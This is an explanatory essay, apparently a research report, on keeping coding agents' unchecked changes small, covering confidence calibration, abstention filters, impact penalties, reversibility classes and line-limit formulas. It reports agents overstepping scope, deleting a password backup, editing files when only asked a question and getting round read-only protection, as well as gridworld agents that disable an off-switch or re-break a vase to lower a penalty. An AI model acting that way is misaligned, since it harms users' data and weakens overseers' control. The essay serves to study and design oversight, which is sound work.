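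Dropping an edit makes sense only when the task doesn't require it, as with renaming variables elsewhere in the function, and an agent can drop such an edit however confident it is that the code is correct. Doubt about specific lines might help when the agent isn't sure whether an edit is necessary. It could write the patch five times and look closely at any edit that appears in only one version. Gros and Devanbu didn't test this use, and a necessary edit that the model usually omits would look just as doubtful as an optional one.

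*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on 777 bugs, 1,041 security weaknesses and 900 review comments. A model's average confidence in a revision can be misleading, because most of the revision is often copied from the original code. Suppose a model rewrites 100 tokens, assigning 99% probability to 99 of them and 30% to the one that decides whether the fix works. The average is about 98%, which hides the doubtful choice, while the lowest probability is 30%.

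In these experiments, the lowest token probability separated right from wrong revisions more widely than average probabilities did. On the bugs, after Platt scaling, its calibration error was 0.04 to 0.07 when the researchers counted only exact matches with the developers' fix as correct. Its scores also fell into five to nine of the ten confidence groups, whereas average probabilities gave every revision nearly the same score and fell into three groups at most.

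Rescaling worked less well on the review comments, leaving calibration errors of up to 0.21. Fitting separate curves to groups of similar tasks reduced the error for CodeLlama-70B, the most accurate model on that task, from 0.21 to 0.10. The researchers chose the settings for this method using the test results, so a company would probably see smaller gains. Review comments often allow several good answers, and a model may give each one a low probability even though it can produce a correct one.

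Lin, Liu and colleagues then simulated withholding revisions whose confidence fell below a chosen threshold. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, the threshold could go no higher than 0.44 with average probabilities, only slightly above the model's overall accuracy of 40.5%. It could go as high as 0.73 with the lower-probability methods and separate curves. A developer could therefore ask to see only revisions with about a 73% chance of being right.

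It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. The models revised short snippets in one attempt, and the researchers judged the revisions by comparing text or running a static analyser, without functional tests. The lowest token probability also tends to fall as a patch gets longer, because each extra token is another chance for a low value. An agent that used this probability to set a size limit might distrust long patches just for being long.

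### Confidence about security

Security is especially hard for an agent to judge, because vulnerable code can work normally until somebody attacks it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next how confident they were that their code was secure. The models wrote solutions to 100 self-contained Python tasks and patches for 125 known vulnerabilities in whole C, Java, PHP and Python projects. Code counted as secure only if it passed functional tests and resisted the benchmark's attack.

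The researchers measured false trust, the share of all outputs that were insecure even though the model had stated at least 80% confidence.

| Model | False trust, self-contained tasks | False trust, whole projects | Calibration error, self-contained tasks | Calibration error, whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 83.2% | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.6% | 70.1% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
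| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9.0% | 73.9% | 0.24 | 0.73 |

A second set of results in the same study shows higher false trust on the self-contained tasks, between 17.5% and 38.3%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The figures for whole projects are alarming either way. The researchers estimate that 45% to 82% of the rise in calibration error comes from patches that didn't build, which running a build would expose. Among patches that did build, the calibration error was still about 0.5.

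Running functional tests before asking about security reduced calibration error by 31% to 39% on the self-contained tasks, but required discarding 46% to 86% of the code. Much of this improvement is automatic. Code that fails the functional tests can't count as secure, so removing it raises the actual success rate towards the models' inflated estimates. This can happen without the models getting any better at telling secure code from insecure code.

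Siddiq and colleagues also had each model revise code when its rescaled confidence that the code was secure fell below 50%. At most 2.4% of the flagged programs became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next broke about 70% of the programs that previously worked, while Gemini broke 7%. These are small or older models, and a current agent would probably do better. Still, an agent that doubts its patch and cannot check it may make it worse by editing it again.

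### Withholding doubtful patches

An agent can also respond to doubt by not submitting a patch. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes early work on "repair abstention", which would stop the repair agent Passerine from attempting bugs it was unlikely to fix. The paper notes that its developers had selected suitable bugs partly by the properties of the correct patch, which nobody knows until the bug has been fixed. This difficulty also affects size limits.

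Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) developed the idea at Google in *Abstain and Validate*. Before any repair, a language model reads only the bug report and estimates the chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the agent doesn't attempt the repair. After a repair, a second filter builds the code, runs relevant tests, and rejects attempts whose last test run failed. A model then describes what a correct fix should do, and a second model call judges the patch against that description and gives a confidence score.

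Google's agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs reported by people and succeeded 11% of the time. Filtering by bug report raised the success rate among the remaining attempts to 21%, and filtering the finished patches raised it to 29%. Using both filters raised it to 35% with moderate thresholds and 53% with strict ones.

These gains seem large compared with the weak discrimination Kaddour and colleagues found. One reason may be that the second filter could use test results, while the agents in that study could not run anything. But the first filter nearly doubled the success rate without using code or tests. Bug reports at Google may vary more in difficulty than SWE-bench Pro tasks, which would make the hopeless ones easier to recognise. Cambronero and colleagues note that the estimates don't need to be well calibrated for filtering, as long as likelier successes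 get higher scores.

Strict filtering also withholds good patches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 110 are correct, and the strict filters keep 40 of the correct ones. If 53% of the patches that pass the filters are correct, reviewers would see about 35 bad patches instead of 890, but they would not see the other 70 good ones. Whether strict filtering is worthwhile depends on how much time reviewers have and how much harm a faulty patch could do.

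Google also tested the second filter on 198 bugs from a live deployment. The bugs were null pointer exceptions, which occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Code owners or other inspectors judged 38% of the patches correct before filtering and 62% of those that passed the filter. Each bug came with a record of where the program had failed, so the agent and the filter had more information than an ordinary complaint would provide.

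The filters accept or reject whole patches, which suits the kind of confidence agents can provide. Low confidence in a 400-line patch is a reason to have someone review it or to leave it out, but it isn't evidence that a 40-line version would be correct.

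## How do impact penalties limit change, and what should they count?

An agent that can't tell which of its patches are wrong could still prefer patches that change less. Before coding agents came into wide use, AI safety researchers proposed encouraging this kind of caution with an impact penalty, an amount subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. They reasoned that nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. If a robot earns a reward only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase. Similarly, a one-sentence request to a coding agent rarely mentions the code that should stay as it is. Developers can build a penalty into training, but an agent could also use one to choose between possible patches.

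### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered an AI powerful enough to do great damage while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, such as filtering spam by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing forbidden actions, they gave the AI the objective

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on *u* so that no amount of success could justify an enormous impact.

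Their baseline is a world in which nobody turned the AI on. They compare the two worlds using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of them, so *R* would probably be large even if nobody had thought to forbid a takeover.

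The paper is theoretical, but two of the problems it raises also apply to code. First, there may be no value of *μ* at which the AI does something useful without also doing something dangerous. Second, many low-impact AIs may have a large impact together. If 100 agents each submit a ten-line patch that nobody checks, the project gains 1,000 unchecked lines.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined a penalty that a computer can calculate in a small simulated world. At each step, the agent receives

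*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the two differ, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. A state is a complete description of the world, such as the positions of the agent and a vase.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

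*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / |*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is its size, and the sum runs over every state *x* in *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) now measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In a world without chance events, it equals *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the quickest route and *γ* is a discount factor such as 0.99. If there is no route, *R* is 0. Setting *γ* to 1 ignores distance, so *R* is 1 for every state the agent can reach. Taking the maximum with 0 means only decreases in *R* count.

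Suppose a world has four states and *γ* is 1. The agent can reach all four from the baseline. After breaking a vase, it can reach only the two where the vase is broken, so the measure is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped only its latest action (the "stepwise inaction" baseline). To catch delayed effects, they also compared what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

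They tested the penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the person ate it. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted, most versions of the penalty led it to save the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

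A third gridworld compared relative reachability with a simpler penalty that was the same for every irreversible change. With the simpler penalty, the agent therefore took the shortest path and pushed a box permanently into a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

These results come from well-tuned penalties. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of *β* and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. A company has no such score for its own software. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld.

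### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task and uses these formulas:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

SCALE(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

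AUP reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*).

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. *R* is the reward for the real task, and *λ* is the weight. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty comparable across situations.

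Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing and 7 and 8 if it acts. PENALTY is 3 + 2 = 5 and SCALE is 16. With *λ* at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, acting lowers the agent's reward by about 0.21.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and an agent with no penalty in five gridworlds. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough.

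| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate permanently into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling an off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

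Relative reachability failed with the vase because the version tested used the never-acted baseline. It failed with the off-switch because it counts only losses, and an agent that avoids shutdown loses nothing. AUP also counts gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version that lacked this model disabled the off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a follow-up, reports that AUP, using just one random auxiliary goal, avoided many side effects in larger simulated worlds.

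If the penalty weight *λ* is too high, the agent won't finish its task. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. PENALTY then equalled SCALE, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, that reward was negative and the agent never finished.

### Choosing between billing patches

An agent can use the same arithmetic to choose between patches. For the billing function, it can do nothing, make the one-line fix or restructure the whole module. Suppose the one-line fix has a value of 8 and an impact of 1. The restructuring has a value of 10, because it also makes later tax changes easier, but an impact of 12. Each option's score is its value minus *w* times its impact, where *w* is the weight.

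| Option | Value | Impact | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-line fix | 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| Restructuring | 10 | 12 | 8.8 | −2 | −110 |

The one-line fix beats the restructuring when 8 − *w* > 10 − 12*w*, that is, when *w* is above 2/11, or about 0.18. Doing nothing beats the one-line fix when 0 > 8 − *w*, that is, when *w* is above 8. The agent therefore makes the one-line fix when the weight is between 2/11 and 8.

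Unlike a fixed line limit, a penalty allows a large change if it is valuable enough. But it can still block necessary work. If the restructuring were the only way to do the job, the agent would do nothing at any weight above 10/12, or about 0.83. Whoever sets the value would need to know how much the company wants the job done.

None of the penalties above depends on how well anyone can check a change. A penalty that did could, for example, use the weight *w* = *w*₀ × (1 − *d*), where *w*₀ is the weight when there are no checks, *d* is again the chance that the checks reveal a defect, and 1 − *d* is the chance that a defect escapes. If *w*₀ is 1, the agent makes the one-line fix when there are no checks and restructures the module only when *d* is above 9/11, or about 82%. If *w*₀ is 10, the agent does nothing until *d* passes 20%, then makes the one-line fix, and restructures the module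 only when *d* is above about 98%.

This formula is a simple assumption, and nobody has tested whether it improves an agent's choices. The weight could also depend on past results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises the weight of an AUP-style penalty after harmful outcomes and lowers it after safe ones.

### When leaving the bug alone does harm

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines how to choose the baseline, measure of change and weight that an impact penalty requires. All three are difficult to choose when a bug keeps doing harm, as the billing bug does with every wrong invoice.

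Doing nothing can be a bad baseline. If an AI is driving a car on a highway and stops acting, the car will probably crash. Likewise, if the agent leaves the billing function alone, more wrong invoices go out, but a penalty measured against inaction doesn't count them. The value of each option therefore has to include that harm. Suppose the scores above left out future invoices, and leaving the bug in place would subtract 5 points. Doing nothing then scores −5, and it is the best option only at penalty weights above 13, instead of above 8.

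As in the sushi example, the starting state isn't a good baseline here. Nobody can unsend an invoice, so an agent that tried to preserve the starting state would have a reason to stop all invoices, including correct ones.

A baseline can also affect whether an agent undoes its own work. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent could fix the function, collect its reward and then restore the bug to reduce the penalty. But an agent should undo some changes. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. A coding agent should also remove any logging it added while looking for a bug. The stepwise baseline penalizes a change when the agent makes it and doesn't cancel the penalty if the agent reverses it, so it discourages restoring the bug but doesn't reward removing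 the logging.

Version control avoids much of this trouble for source code. If the penalty compares only the finished patch with the version the agent started from, temporary logging doesn't count, and neither do changes that colleagues make in the meantime. But this comparison misses effects outside the code, such as database changes and sent invoices.

The measure may also fail to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a process that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of oxygen. In the billing system, a penalty based on the number of amounts changed, or on the total change, would be the same for a patch that corrects 500 invoices by a cent each and one that makes 500 correct invoices wrong by a cent each.

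That means the penalty can count the improvement the company asked for. In the billing example, suppose the patches each correct eight invoices, and each corrected invoice adds 1 to a patch's impact. The one-line fix now has an impact of 9 and the restructuring 20. The agent still prefers the one-line fix to the restructuring when the penalty weight is above 2/11, but it now does nothing when the weight is above 8/9, rather than above 8. With more than 43 corrected invoices, no weight makes the agent choose the one-line fix. As the weight falls, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to restructuring the module, which is the gap that Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

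Even when a useful range exists, a designer can miss it. Lindner and colleagues note that people often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. In the case with eight invoices, a designer who starts at 10 and lowers the weight by 1 at a time would see the agent do nothing at every weight from 10 to 1, then restructure the module at 0.

A penalty also discourages helpful work that nobody requested. If the refund function truncates tax in the same way, fixing it adds to the agent's impact, even though the company might welcome the fix. Excluding wanted effects from the count would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which effects are wanted. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that deciding which parts of the world an AI shouldn't disturb is itself a value judgment.

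### Lines, dependencies and behaviour

A penalty for coding agents can rank two patches differently depending on whether it counts changed lines or affected programs. Suppose one patch changes a single line in a shared settings file so that every program in the company rounds money to the nearest cent instead of dropping fractions of a cent. Another adds a new 300-line invoice-export file that no other code uses yet.

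| What to count | One-line change to the shared setting | 300-line addition in a new file |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 | 300 |
| Edit distance | Fewer than 10 characters | About 10,000 characters |
| Files | 1 | 1 |
| Dependent code | 25 functions that read the setting | None |
| Changed behaviour | Amounts on invoices, refunds and payslips | None until something uses the new code |
| Reversibility | Easy to restore the setting, but not payments already made | Easy, by deleting the file |

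The settings change is by far the riskier patch when measured by dependent code or changed behaviour, although it looks trivial when measured by lines or edit distance. It could break a payroll calculation that is supposed to drop fractions.

Counting changed lines is easy and doesn't require running the code, but it treats a moved line like a new one. If an agent moves 400 lines to another file without altering them, version control may report 400 additions and 400 deletions. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the old text into the new. It distinguishes a changed digit from a rewritten line, but doesn't measure whether the digit matters. The number of files changed shows how widely a patch is spread, but not how many people rely on each file.

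Dependent code is probably the best measure for projects that an agent can't run. A program can read the source and list the functions that call the changed code, but it can miss connections made through settings or a shared database. A tool that follows only function calls would find no dependent code for the rounding change.

Changes in behaviour are the measure closest to what users care about. An agent could run the old and new versions of a program on last month's orders and list every amount that differs. This doesn't require tests, but a person would still have to decide which differences are right. If the agent can't run the program, it can only measure changes to the code's text.

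An impact penalty could also count the effect on future work. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* considers an agent that learns its true objective only later, and shows that it should balance its current reward against its ability to do a range of future tasks. A development team is in a similar position, because it doesn't know what customers will ask for next year. By this measure, a one-line workaround that complicates every later tax change could have more impact than a careful restructuring. AUP, unlike relative reachability, would still penalize a restructuring that made later changes easier, because it counts gains as well as losses.

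### Can the change be undone?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how well someone can reverse them. The billing examples below are invented.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no effect | Act freely | Reading the tax function |
| R1 | Restoring a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Editing the function in a private copy |
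| R2 | A further step, at a known and limited cost, that reaches an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Adding a table to the database |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing who can access the billing system |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | Sending invoices to customers |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without a person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The class therefore depends on where a patch is as well as what it contains. A 400-line restructuring in a private copy can be R1, while a one-line fix becomes part of an R4 action once the company sends invoices based on it.

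Having an undo command isn't enough. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy after a colleague's later edit erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, so the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

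They also found an exception in Git. Their draft list put commits in R1 because a standard command can undo them. When a commit completed a merge, however, that command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

The classes are still uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help. When one of them later reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI help, the new ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and most of the others moved to a less reversible class.

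Reversibility also can't replace checking, because somebody has to notice a mistake before undoing it. Nobody noticed the truncated tax until an accountant complained.

### Stating what the agent may touch

A user can avoid some of these measurement problems by telling the agent what it may change. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a harmless request leaves those limits unclear. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup. Projects usually keep passwords out of version control, so this deletion might not appear in the patch or be included in a line count.

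The researchers gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. They measured how often it took at least one action outside that scope.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers picked these tasks by hand. When they also varied several other features of the tasks, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In another run of the MiniMax test without the stated scope, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The automatic scoring also produced some false positives. A human reviewer who checked a sample of 50 runs agreed with 76% of the violations it flagged.

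The software around the model made a larger difference than the choice of model. On a wider set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. A company could therefore restrain its agent more by making it ask questions than by switching models.

A stated scope works like a penalty on every action outside a boundary, however few lines the action changes. It requires no estimate of impact, but the user has to know where the boundary should be, and the agent has to respect it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that agents sometimes edit files when a user has only asked a question. In their tests, a written rule against changing read-only files stopped two models from getting around the protection, but not a third.

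### Does skill itself limit side effects?

One argument is that capable agents will limit their side effects without any penalty. An agent usually solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in turn, and a solution to one is no use if it ruins the others. To solve a Rubik's cube, for example, people learn moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. An agent that makes a 400-line change in ten steps will fail if the seventh step breaks the work of the first six. Agents that get better at long tasks should therefore get better at precise edits.

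The argument applies only to things the agent's own task depends on. The billing request doesn't depend on another team's monthly payroll report, so an agent can break the report and still complete the request. The agent may even find it easier to replace a confusing module than to work around it, because it can more easily predict how its own code will behave.

The evidence fits a weak version of the argument. In the study by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped less often in OpenHands than in Claude Code and completed slightly more tasks (75% compared with 70%). But agents in Claude Code still completed most of their tasks. And some of the patches that Wang and colleagues inspected had passed their tests despite changing behaviour that the developers left alone.

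Any natural pressure towards precise edits also depends on checks. An agent that runs tests after each step may discover that its seventh step broke the work it did in its second, but if no test covers either step, it can finish without finding out.

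## How large may an unchecked change be?

A graded limit sets a maximum number of changed lines for each level of checking. A company can use a simple formula to calculate each maximum from how often a changed line is defective, how often the checks catch a defect, and how much risk it will accept.

### A formula for the limit

Let *p* be the probability that a changed line contains a defect, and let *d*, as before, be the probability that the available checks reveal it. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches users or later work. Each line produces one with probability *p*(1 − *d*). If lines go wrong independently of each other, the chance that a patch of *n* lines contains at least one escaped defect is

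risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

If the company accepts a risk of at most *r*, the largest patch it can allow is the largest whole number *n* that satisfies

*n* ≤ ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 − *p*(1 − *d*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose *p* is 0.002, or one defect in every 500 lines, and *r* is 5%. With no checks, ln(0.95) / ln(0.998) is about 25.6, so the agent may change 25 lines. With *d* at 0.6 it may change 64, and with *d* at 0.9 it may change 256. These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them.

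| Defect probability per line | Lines allowed, no checks | Lines allowed, *d* = 0.6 | Lines allowed, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 102 | 256 | 1,025 |
| 0.002 | 25 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 12 | 51 |

For small risks, the limit is roughly *r* / (*p*(1 − *d*)), so halving the share of defects that escape, 1 − *d*, doubles the limit. Increasing *d* from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the limit from 256 lines to 512, while increasing it from 0 to 0.27 raises the limit only from 25 lines to 35. Mistakes about *d* therefore matter most when the agent believes its checks are very good.

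Suppose an agent assumes that *d* is 0.9 and changes 256 lines, but its tests reach only 27% of the new lines, as in the Python projects described earlier. Even if the true *d* is as high as 0.27, the risk is about 31%, more than six times the limit.

An agent can allow for this by using the low end of its estimate. In the earlier example, where tests killed 10 of 20 mutants, the low end was 0.27, which gives a limit of 35 lines. The high end, 0.73, would give a limit of 94 lines.

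### Which assumptions matter

The limits barely change if we drop the assumption that defects are independent. However defects cluster, the chance that at least one escapes can't exceed the average number that escape, *n* × *p*(1 − *d*). Keeping that average below 0.05 gives limits of 25, 62 and 250 lines. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil ten lines at once, the real risk is lower than the formula gives, because the same number of defects falls in fewer patches.

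Assuming that every line is equally risky is a bigger problem. When Claude Code was not allowed to run code, it solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the developers' fixes for that benchmark average 14.3 lines. If every failure came from a defective line in a patch of that length, *p* would be about 3%, and an unchecked patch could contain only one line. In TensorBench, Claude 4.7 succeeded at nearly the same rate, 65%, with patches of about 800 lines. The same calculation gives a *p* of about 0.05% and a limit of 102 lines. The models and tasks were different, but the two values of *p* differ by a factor of more than 50, which suggests that many failures come from misunderstanding the task rather than from errors in particular lines.

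The formula can include such misunderstandings. If the agent misreads the task with probability *q*, and the checks catch misreadings as often as other defects, then

risk = 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *d*)) × (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With *q* at 3%, *p* at 0.002 and no checks, the limit falls from 25 lines to 10. With *q* at 10%, even a one-line patch is too risky, so the agent would have to ask a question or find a check that catches more than half of its misreadings.

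The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but tests tend to cover a smaller share of the new lines in larger changes. An agent that measures *d* on ten-line patches and applies it to a 400-line patch will probably allow too large a change.

### When a larger change is worth the risk

The limit so far counts each changed line only as a risk, so an agent could always meet it by changing nothing. It also counts a misaligned heading on an invoice the same as a wrong tax charge. A company that can roughly price its options can compare benefit and harm directly.

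Let *h* be the average loss from one escaped defect:

*h* = daily harm × days until someone notices + cost of reversal.

The expected loss from a patch is then *n* × *p*(1 − *d*) × *h*, and the patch is worth making if its value exceeds this loss. An agent should prefer a large patch to a small one when the extra value exceeds the expected loss from the extra lines.

The company that wants separate tax rates for 30 regions really does need a 400-line patch. Without checks, and with *p* at 0.002, the patch contains 0.8 escaped defects on average and has a 55% chance of containing at least one. Suppose the feature is worth $5,000, and each defect costs $50 a day, goes unnoticed for 190 days, and then costs $500 to put right. Then *h* is $10,000 and the expected loss is $8,000, which is more than the feature is worth, so the company should not release the patch.

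If somebody would notice each defect within two days, *h* would fall to $600 and the expected loss to $480. The same unchecked patch would then be well worth releasing, although it far exceeds the 5% limit. In a private prototype, where a defect harms nobody and costs $100 to undo, the expected loss is $80. Even with the 190-day delay, finding checks that catch 60% of defects would reduce the expected loss to $3,200, which is less than the feature is worth.

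At $10,000 per escaped defect, the 39 unnecessary lines in the 40-line rewrite of the billing function add an expected loss of $780. The rewrite would need to save the company more than that in later work to be worthwhile.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single defect could ruin the company or cause irreversible harm. The company could then strictly limit the chance of such defects and use expected loss for everything else.

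### Splitting a change into smaller patches

An agent could try to satisfy a 25-line limit by dividing the 400-line job into 16 patches. Each patch would have a risk of 4.9%, just under the limit. But if *e* is the chance that a line produces an escaped defect, the chance that two patches of *a* and *b* lines are both free of them is

(1 − *e*)ᵃ × (1 − *e*)ᵇ = (1 − *e*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ,

exactly as for one patch of *a* + *b* lines. The 16 patches together still have a 55% chance of containing an escaped defect.

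The same arithmetic applies to unrelated jobs. If agents submit 100 patches in a month, each with a 5% risk, the chance that at least one defect escapes is 99.4%. A company that wants a 5% risk for the whole month could allow only 25 unchecked lines in total across the 100 patches.

Splitting a change helps if somebody learns something between patches. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the defects when reading short patches but only 30% when reading all 400 lines at once. The risk is 27% with splitting and 43% without it. The improvement comes entirely from the higher detection rate, *d*. A reviewer who spots the wrong tie rule in the first region's patch can also stop the agent from repeating it in the other 29 regions.

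Splitting can also limit the damage if the company releases each patch separately and stops when a defect appears. If every defect appears before the next release, the chance of releasing at least one faulty patch is still 55%, because the company stops only after the first one is out. But the average number of faulty patches released falls from 0.78 to 0.55, and the company has at most one to undo. If defects stay hidden, splitting brings none of these benefits.

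### Adjusting the limit after mistakes

Since nobody knows *p* or *d* exactly, a company could instead start with a guess and adjust it after seeing what goes wrong. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, provide a method for this that requires no model of how mistakes arise. A number λ controls how boldly the system acts. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

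new λ = λ + η(ε − ℓ).

Here ε is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets how quickly the system reacts. If λ is the line limit for unchecked patches, ε is 5% and η is 20, then each sound patch (ℓ = 0) raises the limit by one line and each faulty patch (ℓ = 1) lowers it by 19. One faulty patch in every 20 therefore leaves the limit unchanged.

Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average loss after *t* decisions is at most

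ε + ((λ₁ − λₛ) / η + *K*) / *t*,

where λ₁ is the starting value. The proof requires the system to be "eventually safe", which means that if λ stays at or below some value λₛ for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps will be acceptable. A line limit meets this condition easily, because an agent with a limit of zero changes nothing and so introduces no faults. With a starting limit of 25, λₛ at 0 and *K* at 1, the bound is 5% + 2.25 / *t*, or 7.25% after 100 tasks and about 5.2% after 1,000. It holds even if the tasks get harder or the defects are related. But it counts tasks on which the agent changed nothing as successes, so it doesn't promise that the agent will do useful work.

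In one simulation of the method, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and a faster belt meant more items but a higher share of failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the method kept average failures within the 5% target without knowing in advance how speed affected them. In another simulation, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians. With η at 100 or more, it avoided collisions and arrived within 18 seconds, but with η at 50 it reacted too slowly and hit a pedestrian. A robot with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived.

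The robot at the conveyor belt detects immediately when it has dropped an item, but a company rarely learns so quickly that an unchecked patch is faulty. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the same theory, states that the agent must observe what actually happened, even if only after a delay, to calculate its loss.

Missing checks can defeat this requirement because faults go unnoticed or are noticed late. If people notice only one faulty patch in five, and the company records the other four as sound, the method holds the recorded fault rate to about 5% while the real rate could settle near 25%. If they notice fewer than one in 20, the limit would tend to rise even if every patch were faulty. If an accountant complains about a patch 30 tasks after its release, and nothing else has gone wrong, the limit has risen from 25 lines to 55 in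 the meantime, and the complaint lowers it only to 36.

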